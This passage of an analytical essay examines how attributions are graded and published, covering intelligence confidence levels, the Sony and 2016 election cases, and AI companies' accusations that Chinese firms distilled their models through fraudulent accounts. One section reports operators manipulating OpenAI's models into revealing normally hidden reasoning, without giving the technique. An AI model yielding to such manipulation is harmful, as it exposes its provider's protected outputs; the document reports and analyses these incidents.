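Analysts used confidence levels before they had to explain them. One example is the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the Iraq War. The National Intelligence University says the estimate contained unexplained confidence language. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence and explain the basis for it.

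### Grading individual reports

A confidence level covers a whole judgement, which may draw on dozens of reports. For a single report, agencies use the Admiralty System, which Unit 42 adapted for its evidence scores. The system grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. The letters run from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and F means that nobody can yet judge the source. In Kent's list of the numbers, 1 means that independent or reliable sources have confirmed the information, 2 that it is probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful, 5 probably false, and 6 that nobody can judge it.

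The source and the information need separate grades because a dependable source can pass on a false rumour, and a habitual liar can report something that others confirm. F and 6 come last on their scales, but they mean "cannot be judged" rather than "worst". Alder would have to grade the former Birch engineer F at first because it would have no earlier reports from the engineer to compare, but the story might still be true.

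Even a report graded A1 might prove that an account used an address in Shanghai and still be almost useless for showing who trained which model. Two reports also don't confirm each other if they share an origin, as when two newspapers quote the same unnamed official.

### How readers understand the words

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which followed Kent's article in the CIA's journal, reports a survey that found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement about most other terms. Later researchers have tested whether an official scale resolves this disagreement.

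In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight statements from US intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought its authors had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the words alone, one could click a link to the Directive 203 table, one could see the official range by hovering over the phrase, and one saw the range in brackets straight after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

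The researchers then divided the overlap between each participant's range and the official one by the total span of the two. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. Someone who read it as 1–15% shared 10 points out of a total span of 19 and scored 53%.

*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) argues that this measure is too harsh. A participant who read "likely" as 60–75% scored only 60%, although that whole range lies inside the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data by calculating what share of each participant's range fell inside the official one. They also dropped 190 answers in which the lowest estimate was above the highest.

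| Format | Average overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Average overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The formats ranked in much the same order in both analyses. Putting the range in brackets helped a lot more than a separate table, which helped a little. One reason is that fewer than half the people given a link to the table clicked on it. Even with the range in brackets, 18% of participants' best estimates fell outside it. Participants had the most trouble with "unlikely" in every format. They were not officials, which makes the experiment more relevant to public accusations, since most people who read them have no training in the terms either.

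Giving a range in brackets can also mislead readers. Mandel and Irwin point out that the range in "likely (55–80%)" only defines the word, but readers may think the analyst worked it out for the specific event. The analyst's own estimate might be 75–85%, which spans two official terms. They suggest that analysts could drop the words and give their own range for each judgement. In a later experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's scale, ranges alone and words with ranges both produced better agreement than words alone.

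Agencies have resisted giving numerical probabilities because they fear readers will think someone calculated them. That fear may fade as agencies use the numbers. Wintle and colleagues cite a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" beside its verbal estimates from 2004 to 2011. Its members objected at first, then got used to the figures and gave more attention to their estimates.

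Readers who ask a chatbot to explain an attribution may be further misled about how likely it is. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 language models on 11 expressions of probability. The models tended to assign the expressions higher probabilities than people do.

### One judgement with two confidence levels

In January 2017 the CIA, FBI and NSA published a declassified assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, with a note on method, *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017). All three agencies had high confidence that President Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that Putin and his government had "aspired" to help Donald Trump's chances when possible, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

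The NSA therefore accepted the conclusion but thought the support for it was weaker. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Findings on the 2017 Intelligence Community Assessment* (2018) called the difference reasonable and said the agencies had debated it openly.

In May 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of how the agencies had reached their conclusions. The *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found that the "aspired" judgement had not merited high confidence. An annex to the assessment said that high confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources, but the agencies had emphasised only one highly classified CIA report. The rest of the case was an inference from the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and the reasoning that harming one candidate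 in a two-person race helps the other.

The reviewers also traced where the grade had come from. The first draft treated Russia's three supposed goals as one finding. Several good sources supported the first two, undermining the democratic process and denigrating Clinton, and everyone at the drafting meeting was comfortable with high confidence in those. The NSA and a few others objected to giving "aspired" the same grade, so the authors made it a separate judgement. The reviewers wrote that it then "struggled to stand" on its own.

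Other problems made the grade harder to defend. The main authors had less than a week to write the draft, and the assessment did not explore alternative explanations. It left out some credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. Agency heads also insisted on adding a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump, and cited it in the classified text as support for "aspired". Everyone the Senate committee interviewed said the dossier played no part in the analysis. That can be true despite the citation, because the authors first learned of the dossier when the draft was largely finished.

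The review was politically charged. Ratcliffe accused Obama-era officials of having "manipulated intelligence" and, as The Japan Times noted, did not mention that the reviewers had found the overall assessment defensible. Outsiders cannot read the secret report at the centre of the dispute, but the reviewers' main criticism does not depend on anyone's motives. The agencies' published assessment defined high confidence, and a judgement that depended largely on one report did not meet that definition. The NSA had raised the same problem at the time.

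### Why each claim needs its own grade

An accusation of distillation can contain up to five claims, so it is easy to bundle them in the same way. ODNI similarly explains in its note on method that attributing an intrusion usually involves a series of judgements, including who the likely perpetrator was and whether a foreign government had a role. If an accuser gives several judgements a single grade, readers will naturally apply it to each one.

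The weaker claims also drag down the probability of the whole story. Suppose Alder has no doubt that someone made the requests, and reaches these invented figures for three further claims:

| Claim | Probability | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor: Birch controlled the accounts | 0.9 | High | Payment records, addresses and prompts agree |
| Training: Birch trained a model on the answers, given that it controlled the accounts | 0.8 | Moderate | The former engineer's story, and requests that look like training data |
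| State: officials knew, given that both other claims are true | 0.65 | Low | Inference from how closely the government usually watches AI companies |

The probability that all three are true is

$$P(\text{actor}) \times P(\text{training} \mid \text{actor}) \times P(\text{state} \mid \text{actor, training}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.65 \approx 0.47.$$

In 1,000 cases like this one, Birch would control the accounts in 900, and Alder would have accused the wrong company in the other 100. Birch would also have trained on the answers in 720 of those 900, and officials would have known in 468 of those 720. Each step is more likely than not, yet the full story is slightly more likely to be false than true. A reader who averaged the three figures would get 0.78 and think the story was likely.

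The second and third figures must be conditional, as the vertical bars in the formula indicate. Alder must estimate how probable training is if Birch controlled the accounts, so that it doesn't count its doubts about who controlled them twice. Officials might have known that Birch was using the accounts even if Birch never trained on the answers, so 0.47 is not the probability that they knew of Birch's conduct.

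Kent warned that because "we believe" and "likely" could each stand for 75%, a literal-minded reader of "we believe it likely" might multiply them to get 56%. He thought this ridiculous because both expressions describe the same claim. Here, the actor, the training and the state are the subjects of separate claims, so multiplying the probabilities is correct.

The combined probability is much harder to calculate when the estimates are given in words. If Alder had called the actor claim "very likely" and the other two "likely" on the American scale, the product could be anything from 24% ($0.80 \times 0.55 \times 0.55$) to 61% ($0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.80$). Even a rough numerical estimate for each claim would avoid this.

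Alder would also have to define its confidence levels, because no common scale binds private companies. Directive 203 applies only to American intelligence agencies, and Unit 42 and Anthropic each decide for themselves what "high confidence" means. Companies can still adopt the official terms and apply them to each claim separately. Alder could then write that Birch very likely (about 90%) controlled the accounts, and explain in the next sentence why it has high confidence in that. It could also say that Birch probably trained on the answers, but that it has only moderate confidence in this because it has never seen Birch's training data.

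## Why do governments accuse in public, and what do they keep secret?

A government that has worked out who was behind an intrusion still has to decide whether to say so. It can accuse the culprit in public, complain in private, or tell only its allies and keep watching. If it does accuse in public, it may have excellent evidence that it can't release without helping the people it is accusing. Outsiders then have to judge the accusation from the little evidence that is published, without knowing what else the government has.

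### Reasons to accuse and reasons to stay silent

Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, advise governments to decide, before an intrusion happens, what they want public accusations to achieve. One common aim is deterrence. The Dutch defence ministry argued in 2018 that a state that has to answer for its actions will calculate differently from an attacker who stays anonymous. The evidence that accusations deter attackers is poor. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of disclosures about nine hacking groups, which concluded that the disclosures had "unequivocally failed" as deterrents. The groups did tend to pause their operations, much as APT1 did, so exposure can delay attackers even if it doesn't deter them.

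Naming an attacker can also prompt possible victims to protect themselves. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, explained in 2020 that network administrators have far more flaws to fix than they have time for. They fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it.

A public accusation can also make it easier for governments to win support for other measures, such as sanctions or a condemnation at the United Nations. In 2014 the US government unsealed its charges against five Chinese officers while preparing for a presidential summit with China, and the charges helped push hacking up the agenda. Intelligence agencies have a more self-interested motive, because they compete for money and a famous case helps them justify their budgets.

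The main argument for silence is that an accusation shows the accused what the accuser can see. The hackers may abandon the servers that investigators were monitoring, and an allied agency watching the same group may lose its view too. Occasionally investigators gain more than they lose, because they can watch the exposed operators clean up. A government may also fear retaliation, or worry that it will look hypocritical for complaining about ordinary spying. Publicity might even encourage other states to do the same thing. Some observers think that publicity about Russian influence operations in the United States encouraged Iran to expand its own. But if nobody objects to the conduct, it may come to seem acceptable.

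These considerations affect how much evidence the public sees. In April 2018, after a tip from British intelligence, Dutch officers caught four GRU officers near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, in a car containing equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Dutch government expelled the men but said nothing publicly until October, when it displayed their passports, photographs of their equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. The GRU already knew that the Dutch had caught its men, so the display revealed very little to it. Egloff and Smeets point out that going public would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU's computers.

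### What motive and timing can show

Political evidence concerns why a state would have acted, including its motive, what it stood to gain, the timing, and how well the act fits its policies. Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut (2023), in *Whodunit in Cyberspace*, argue that forensic work establishes where, when and how an act took place, but that investigators also need to know why to work out who was ultimately responsible. They add that forensic findings may play only a minor part in a government's final decision to accuse.

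Political evidence can suggest suspects, but it often isn't enough to choose between them. Suppose that the 300 accounts mostly asked Alder's model for help with hard coding problems, and that two months later Birch released a model that was much better at coding. Birch has an obvious motive and the timing fits, but all of its competitors want better coding models too, and they release new ones so often that one of them would probably have done so in the same two months anyway. The timing would be stronger evidence if it were harder to match by chance, for example if the requests had stopped on the date Birch later gave for finishing its collection of training data.

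Motive is even less useful for showing what a government did. Egloff and Smeets reproduce a ten-step scale by the researcher Jason Healey, which runs from a state that helps to stop an operation to one that carries it out by combining its own forces with outside hackers. States in between ignore, encourage, support or order the operation. If Birch's success benefits China, it does so in nearly all of these cases, so the benefit cannot show which one applies.

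A forger can also easily exploit motives by waiting until another state has an obvious grievance. A striking motive is a good reason to look for technical links, but it should carry little weight if investigators find none.

### What official accusations usually contain

*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023), a study for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, compares how four governments accuse other states. It covers 164 official attributions between 2014 and 2023: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. All of them included some details of the operation, but only some included or mentioned evidence. Governments gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only "a few instances". The study's summary gives no exact count for either.

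A public accusation may mention evidence but reveal little about it. A third of Australia's public statements referred to advice from its intelligence agencies, which shows who was convinced but not why. Germany once cited "reliable findings" without specifying them. Australia never explicitly stated a level of confidence or likelihood. Japan did so once, calling it "highly likely" that the Chinese government was behind the hacking group APT40.

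The amount of technical detail depends largely on who makes the announcement. Cybersecurity agencies include it in their alerts because their readers need it, but foreign ministries seldom do. The United States made 32% of its attributions through more than one channel at once, so a political statement might come out on the same day as a technical alert. Rupp and Paulus probably understate how much evidence the United States published, because they examined press releases about criminal charges, not the indictments. All four countries are on friendly terms, and other governments may behave differently.

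Some governments repeat an accusation without making it themselves. In March 2023, German and South Korean agencies issued a warning about a group called Kimsuky. They noted in a footnote that security researchers regularly link the group to a North Korean intelligence agency, and said nothing more about the link.

### The attack on Sony Pictures

In November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures. The group also stole films and confidential messages, and threatened the studio's employees and the cinemas that showed its films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

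On 19 December the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible. The FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave three reasons:

- The software that wiped Sony's computers resembled malware that the FBI knew North Koreans had written, down to specific lines of code.
- Internet addresses written into the software had exchanged traffic with addresses associated with known North Korean infrastructure.
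- The tools resembled those in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies, which the FBI also blamed on North Korea.

The FBI withheld the rest to protect "sensitive sources and methods". Each of the three reasons compared the Sony attack with something the FBI had already attributed to North Korea, but the statement gave no evidence for those earlier attributions. It also gave no level of confidence and contained no code or addresses that outsiders could examine.

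Many security researchers were unconvinced that North Korea had hacked Sony. Marc Rogers of the internet company CloudFlare called the evidence "weak", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Was North Korea behind the Sony hack?*. The Los Angeles Times' *The Sony hack* (2014) reported that Rogers had also argued that the attackers knew Sony's network and passwords so well that an insider was the simplest explanation, though he conceded that outsiders could have learned these things over time. The security firm Norse blamed six individuals, including at least one former Sony employee who had lost their job that May, Rayman (2014) reported. AFP's *Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack* (2014) quoted John Dickson, a former air force intelligence officer, who doubted that North Korea had the skills to do it alone.

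CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, had high confidence in the attribution to North Korea and complained that the sceptics had produced no evidence against it, according to Character Media's *Did North Korea Hack Sony?*. But a writer in Slate's *Sony Hacks and North Korea* (2015) believed neither the FBI nor Rogers, and Schneier (2014), in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, advised readers to be sceptical of tidy explanations until they knew more.

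Schneier's advice was the most sensible at the time. The doubters were right that the published evidence proved little, but that was a poor reason to think the FBI was wrong. The FBI might have published the same three paragraphs whether its secret evidence was strong or weak. The insider theory also needed its own evidence.

*N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (Sanger and Fackler, January 2015) reported that the NSA set out to break into North Korea's computer systems in 2010, and that it also got into networks in China and Malaysia that North Korean hackers favoured. According to CIO's *Inside North Korea's network, NSA saw signs of Sony attack*, the agency noticed signs of the attack on Sony but grasped their importance only in retrospect. CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea for Sony* (2015) reported that officials said this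 intelligence led President Obama to blame North Korea.

Officials told two reporters that the NSA was inside North Korea's networks. That would explain why the FBI was so certain and published so little, since a full account would have exposed the NSA's access. But readers still couldn't examine the intelligence and had to rely on what the officials had said.

In September 2018, US prosecutors made a much fuller case public when they unsealed charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The supporting statement by FBI agent Shields (2018) in *Criminal Complaint* is more than 170 pages long. Shields drew on about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, about 85 formal requests to foreign countries, and analysis of the victims' computers.

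Shields first connected the Sony attack to other intrusions, including the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The intruders had reused computers, accounts and aliases across operations, and their malicious programs were technically similar. Shields then connected the intruders to Park, who worked for Chosun Expo, a company Shields described as a front for the North Korean government. An account that Park used there had several links to another account in the name "Kim Hyon Woo", probably an alias. That second account was connected to at least three accounts that the intruders had used against their victims, including Sony and the Bangladeshi bank.

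The group's other targets also made the insider theory less plausible. They included a cinema chain and a British company that was making a series about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*. A resentful former employee might well attack Sony, but would have no obvious reason to attack a British television producer or rob the central bank of Bangladesh. Motive helped to separate the suspects here, but only because technical evidence had already linked the attacks.

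Shields had to show only probable cause for an arrest, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and Park is legally presumed innocent. But the complaint makes it very likely that the FBI was right in 2014, even though the evidence the FBI published then was poor.

It doesn't follow that outsiders should have believed the FBI in December 2014, because they could not tell whether its short statement reflected excellent intelligence or a mistake. The government had also relied on secret intelligence for its 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which was wrong.

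The complaint also suggests that governments can sometimes replace secret evidence with evidence they can publish. Shields built the case from searches of accounts, companies' records and malware, without having to reveal what the NSA had seen inside North Korea. But the complaint became public almost four years after the attack, too late to help anyone decide how to respond.

### Ways of releasing secret evidence

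Governments can also release part of their evidence sooner. The usual methods let outsiders check different things.

| Method | What outsiders can check | What usually remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified summary | Whether the reasoning makes sense | The sources, and how much depends on each |
| Technical advisory | Whether the same traces appear on their own systems | How investigators linked the traces to a state |
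| Indictment | Names, dates, accounts and the alleged links between them | The defence's answer, unless there is a trial |
| Briefing to allies | Nothing, though the allies may see sensitive evidence | The evidence itself |
| Joint statement | Which governments accept the accusation | How many of them investigated for themselves |

A declassified summary can hide a weakness that is obvious in the full version. Readers of the declassified 2017 assessment of Russian election interference could not see that its judgement about Putin's hopes for Trump depended largely on one CIA report.

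Technical advisories help defenders but, as Rupp and Paulus stress, the addresses and methods they list do not by themselves link a group of hackers to a state. Kuehn and colleagues warn that faulty advisories undermine trust in later attributions, and cite a December 2016 US report on Russian hacking as an example.

Accusers can share some details privately with people who can test them. When prosecutors unsealed the charges against Park, they gave security companies detailed information about the group's accounts to help the companies' own investigations. Alder could do something similar. It might not want to publish how it detects distillers, because Birch could then evade detection. But if privacy law allowed, it could give other AI companies the payment details and addresses behind the 300 accounts and ask whether they had seen them too.

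Governments brief one another in much the same way. In 2022, a week after publicly blaming Russia for a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat, Germany shared its analysis with other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Such briefings are most useful when the recipients have the expertise to challenge them.

The number of governments that join an accusation doesn't show how many independent sources support it. In July 2021 the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, NATO and others blamed Chinese state hackers for exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. If they all relied on one government's intelligence, the accusation had only one source. Rupp and Paulus found that governments sometimes support an ally's accusation without making their own assessment, and that they sometimes lack the capacity to verify the intelligence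 they receive.

Publishing more detail has practical advantages for the accuser. In EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance*, Rupp argues that a detailed account leaves less room for rival explanations, and that outsiders who can verify an accusation can support it. The FBI had neither advantage in December 2014, when its short statement left plenty of room for the insider theory.

### The demand for a complete chain of evidence

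Accused states usually deny the accusation and criticise the evidence. After the Exchange accusation, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected that the technical details released by the United States "do not constitute a complete chain of evidence". A month earlier, President Vladimir Putin had claimed that Russia's accusers had never produced any evidence. That was false, because the Dutch had displayed the contents of the GRU officers' car, and in 2018 American prosecutors had charged twelve Russian intelligence officers over hacking related to the 2016 election and identified their units.

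China's objection is harder to dismiss, because governments that protect their sources do leave gaps. But the Sony case shows that an accusation with gaps can still be true. Hardly any attribution could publicly trace every step from the victim's computers to the official who gave the order, so it is more useful to ask which step is missing and who else could be responsible given the remaining evidence. In the FBI's statement about Sony, the missing step was proof that the earlier malware and infrastructure were North Korean.

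According to Rupp and Paulus, China began making its own public attributions of intrusions in 2020, and it has since accused the NSA of breaking into a Chinese military research university. The accusation is plausible because the NSA reportedly broke into North Korea's networks and, according to Egloff and Smeets, gained deep access to those of the United Nations. But a record of spying is political evidence and cannot show that the NSA carried out this particular intrusion.

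To meet the standard that China set for the United States, Chinese investigators would have to publish every step from the university's computers to the NSA. A fairer test is whether they have published enough to rule out other intruders, such as someone who had copied the NSA's tools. If they have kept the decisive evidence secret to protect their sources, they may still be right, as the FBI very probably was about Sony, but outsiders would again have no way to tell.

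## What evidence have AI companies published against their rivals?

Between January 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publicly accused others of distilling their models without permission. Their accusations became much more detailed over that time, and Anthropic has now named seven Chinese companies. But most of the detail is the accusers' own counts and descriptions, and outsiders have seen very little of the underlying records.

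### The first accusations

OpenAI made the first complaint in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model caused American technology shares to fall. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI made a fuller accusation in a memo to Congress. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to "free-ride" on American models, and described activity by accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said the employees had written code to get access to American models.

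OpenAI's claims about DeepSeek are mainly about access and the actor. A link to employees is better evidence than a Chinese IP address, although "associated with" could mean anything from a work email address to a shared payment card. The phrase "free-ride" goes further, because it implies that DeepSeek's models got some of their ability from OpenAI's.

Google published its own complaint in the same month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reported that Google had counted more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in a single campaign. Google called this intellectual property theft but blamed only companies and researchers in general. Security firms do roughly the same when they describe a hacking group without naming a state, and it meant Google had less to prove.

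### Anthropic's report of February 2026

On 23 February Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

| Company | Exchanges | Main link to the company, according to Anthropic | Other explanations to rule out |
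|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers | The researchers were using Claude for private or unrelated work |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Someone borrowed the names, or the staff were a few customers among many |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and a match with MiniMax's public product plans | The infrastructure belonged to a reseller, and competitors had similar plans |

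Request metadata is information that accompanies a request, such as the IP address it came from or the software that sent it. If it led to named people, it could be as revealing as the operators' mistakes that helped solve several intrusion cases. Anthropic does not reveal what the metadata contained. A researcher's work email address in thousands of requests would be hard to explain innocently, but a common surname and a city would prove little. A forger could easily copy details from a public profile, but would need a reason to keep using them across hundreds of accounts.

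In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found that different accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. This is good evidence that the accounts formed one activity cluster, but a reseller could have been running it.

The case against MiniMax depends partly on timing. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was allegedly training. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary programmers also switch quickly to new models, so the speed is weak evidence of who was sending the requests. Anthropic reported only that the timings fitted MiniMax's public plans. Because it detected the campaign early, it could also have recorded which abilities it expected MiniMax's next model to gain, then published that prediction after the release so readers could compare it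 with the model.

Anthropic did not define the "high confidence" it expressed in these attributions or give a probability. It also did not separately state how confident it was that the companies were using the exchanges to improve their own models. It wrote that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but did not measure how much. It did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the campaigns, although it warned that models distilled in this way could end up in military and surveillance systems.

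Anthropic ends the report by saying it is publishing it to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". But the report contains no IP addresses, account names, payment details or dates for individual campaigns, and its only prompt is an approximation of the real ones. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so some outsiders may have seen much better evidence than the public has.

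### The letter about Alibaba and the September report

Reporters revealed Anthropic's next accusation, which it had made in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) described the letter on 24 June 2026, two weeks after Anthropic sent it. Anthropic alleged that operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The operators had concentrated on software engineering and on reasoning through long tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

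Those figures work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day. One programmer could easily send that many, so the suspicion has to come from what the accounts had in common. The word "affiliated" also leaves it unclear who was responsible. It could cover Alibaba's employees, a contractor or a data vendor with Alibaba among its clients.

Anthropic's report of 10 September attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two totals can't be added together. But even if every exchange in the letter took place after 1 May, the new total implies that Alibaba generated more than 120 million between 6 June and the end of July. That is at least 2.1 million a day, over three times the earlier average. The report does not explain the difference. The campaign may have grown after Anthropic discovered it, which would fit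 the reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Or Anthropic may have later attributed to Alibaba other traffic it had already recorded, which would mean that its counts depend heavily on how it decides which traffic belongs to a cluster.

The September report also contains a much more specific claim about training. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning, then saved the results and used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic does not explain how it knows which versions were involved or say when the material for each was collected. With those dates, outsiders could check whether the exchanges came early enough to be used in training each version.

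Anthropic also attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's February total. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, over 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days, and over 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi in 20 days. It again claimed high confidence in its attributions.

Some of the inferences are weaker than that grade suggests. For example, Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that hides the connection. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect other people's conversations for training. That may be right, but Chinese customers pay well for American models, so MiniMax could also have wanted the revenue and hidden its ownership because the business broke the providers' rules.

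### OpenAI, Moonshot and the dates of the traffic

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI described a campaign in which operators manipulated its models into repeating their normally hidden reasoning as visible text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". This wording is cautious, since the same activity may also be consistent with something else.

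*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

At the peak, then, each user sent about four prompts. A single operator could produce that pattern by spreading the work over thousands of accounts. Unconnected people who had picked up the same trick could also produce it, and outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August. OpenAI itself wrote that it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one actor, but it attributed a core cluster to people linked to Moonshot (quoted in Spanish in Erard, 2026, *OpenAI dispara contra los creadores de Kimi por supuestamente copiar su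 IA*).

Separating the core cluster from the rest was good practice. But Johnson pointed out that OpenAI published no technical evidence or reasoning for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons", so readers cannot judge whether "linked to" means that Moonshot employed these people, hired them or bought from them.

The dates matter because Moonshot had released a preview of its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and many people were already arguing about whether K3 was a product of distillation. The traffic OpenAI recorded on 24 and 25 July came more than a week too late to train that preview. Only the low-level activity between 1 and 16 July could have contributed, and Moonshot would have had at most two weeks to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. Two weeks could be enough for a small final round of training, but not for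 most of K3's development.

OpenAI's public comments fit this timeline. On 22 July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). The later traffic could still have been used to train an updated K3 or its successor. Moonshot may also have distilled OpenAI's models earlier by some other route. But the September report isn't evidence either way about the preview, and anyone who cites it as proof that K3 came from OpenAI's models has the order of events wrong.

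Anthropic's figures for Moonshot cover a more useful period, May through July. To use them as evidence about K3, Anthropic would still have to publish how many of the 23 million exchanges came before the preview.

### What a provider's logs can prove

Logs are strong evidence for the access claim. The provider could misread or even invent its records, but other companies keep records too. Some of the traffic reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, and payment processors have records of the cards.

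The claim about who was responsible is harder to support because people can buy access through proxies. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, citing research by Zilan Qian, describes customers who include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. They may pay 70–90% less than the official price. If a provider requires an in-person identity check, agents recruit people in poor countries to take it. Several customers may share one subscription. A fraudulent account is therefore good evidence that someone evaded the provider's rules, but the user could be a student who wanted help with an essay.

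In February, Anthropic described a proxy network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, it reported that Alibaba had used two large pools of accounts, and that some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assigned a whole pool to one company would have attributed DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's requests to Alibaba.

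Even when the right company is in the pool, the size of its campaign depends on how the provider counts. Suppose that 400,000 of the two million requests in the invented Alder case contain the same unusual grading instruction, and that 5,000 of those also carry metadata that identifies Birch's staff. Alder could report:

- 5,000 requests, if it counts only those with a direct link to Birch;
- 400,000, if it assumes that one customer wrote every request with the grading instruction;
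- two million, if it assumes that Birch had the accounts to itself.

The same logs could therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of 400, depending on the counting rule. Anthropic has not published its rule, so its totals are hard to interpret even for a reader who fully trusts the company.

The requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded from its own customers are more direct evidence of its involvement. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 of them in ten days, sent through 5,380 accounts. If a customer sent a distinctive prompt only to Kimi and it turned up in Anthropic's logs, Moonshot or a company between Moonshot and the customer must have passed it on. An intermediary would have had little reason to do this, since Claude generally costs more than Kimi and dishonest resellers tend to substitute cheaper models for expensive ones. The customers have their own copies of what they sent,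 so Anthropic could ask some of them to confirm the match. Their confirmation would be much better public evidence than another request total, and Anthropic could get it without revealing its detection methods.

Logs usually provide only indirect evidence of training. Anthropic argues that the requests look like training data because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. That pattern makes casual use very unlikely, but the requests could still have come from a company testing its model against Claude or a data vendor collecting outputs to sell. The logs would not show a company buying other people's transcripts, a trade that Uren also describes.

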